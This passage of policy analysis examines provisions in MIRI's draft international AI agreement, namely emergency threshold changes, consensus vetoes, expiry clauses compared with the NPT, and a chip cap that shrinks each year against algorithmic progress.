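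Under MIRI's draft, the director of the technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. The draft presents the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. The requirement would protect an exclusion equally well, because the state that benefits from the exclusion could veto its removal.

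An expiry date reverses this. If the exclusion lapses after three years unless both sides renew it, the state that wants to keep it has to persuade the other. States without nuclear weapons lost this kind of leverage under the NPT. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, removing a deadline at which those states could have demanded more from the five that had nuclear weapons. Expiry also works only while both sides would rather keep the agreement than leave it. A government facing the loss of its closed sites might withdraw, and a superpower would not obey MIRI's requirement that a departing state first surrender or disable its large clusters.

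A cap that shrinks on a schedule is less abrupt, because the parties never face a single date when they must choose between opening everything to inspection and leaving the treaty. If they lowered the cap by a third each year, the 10,000 chips would become about 3,000 after three years, though generals would object to each cut. With algorithms improving threefold a year, those 3,000 chips could still do what 80,000 could at the start.
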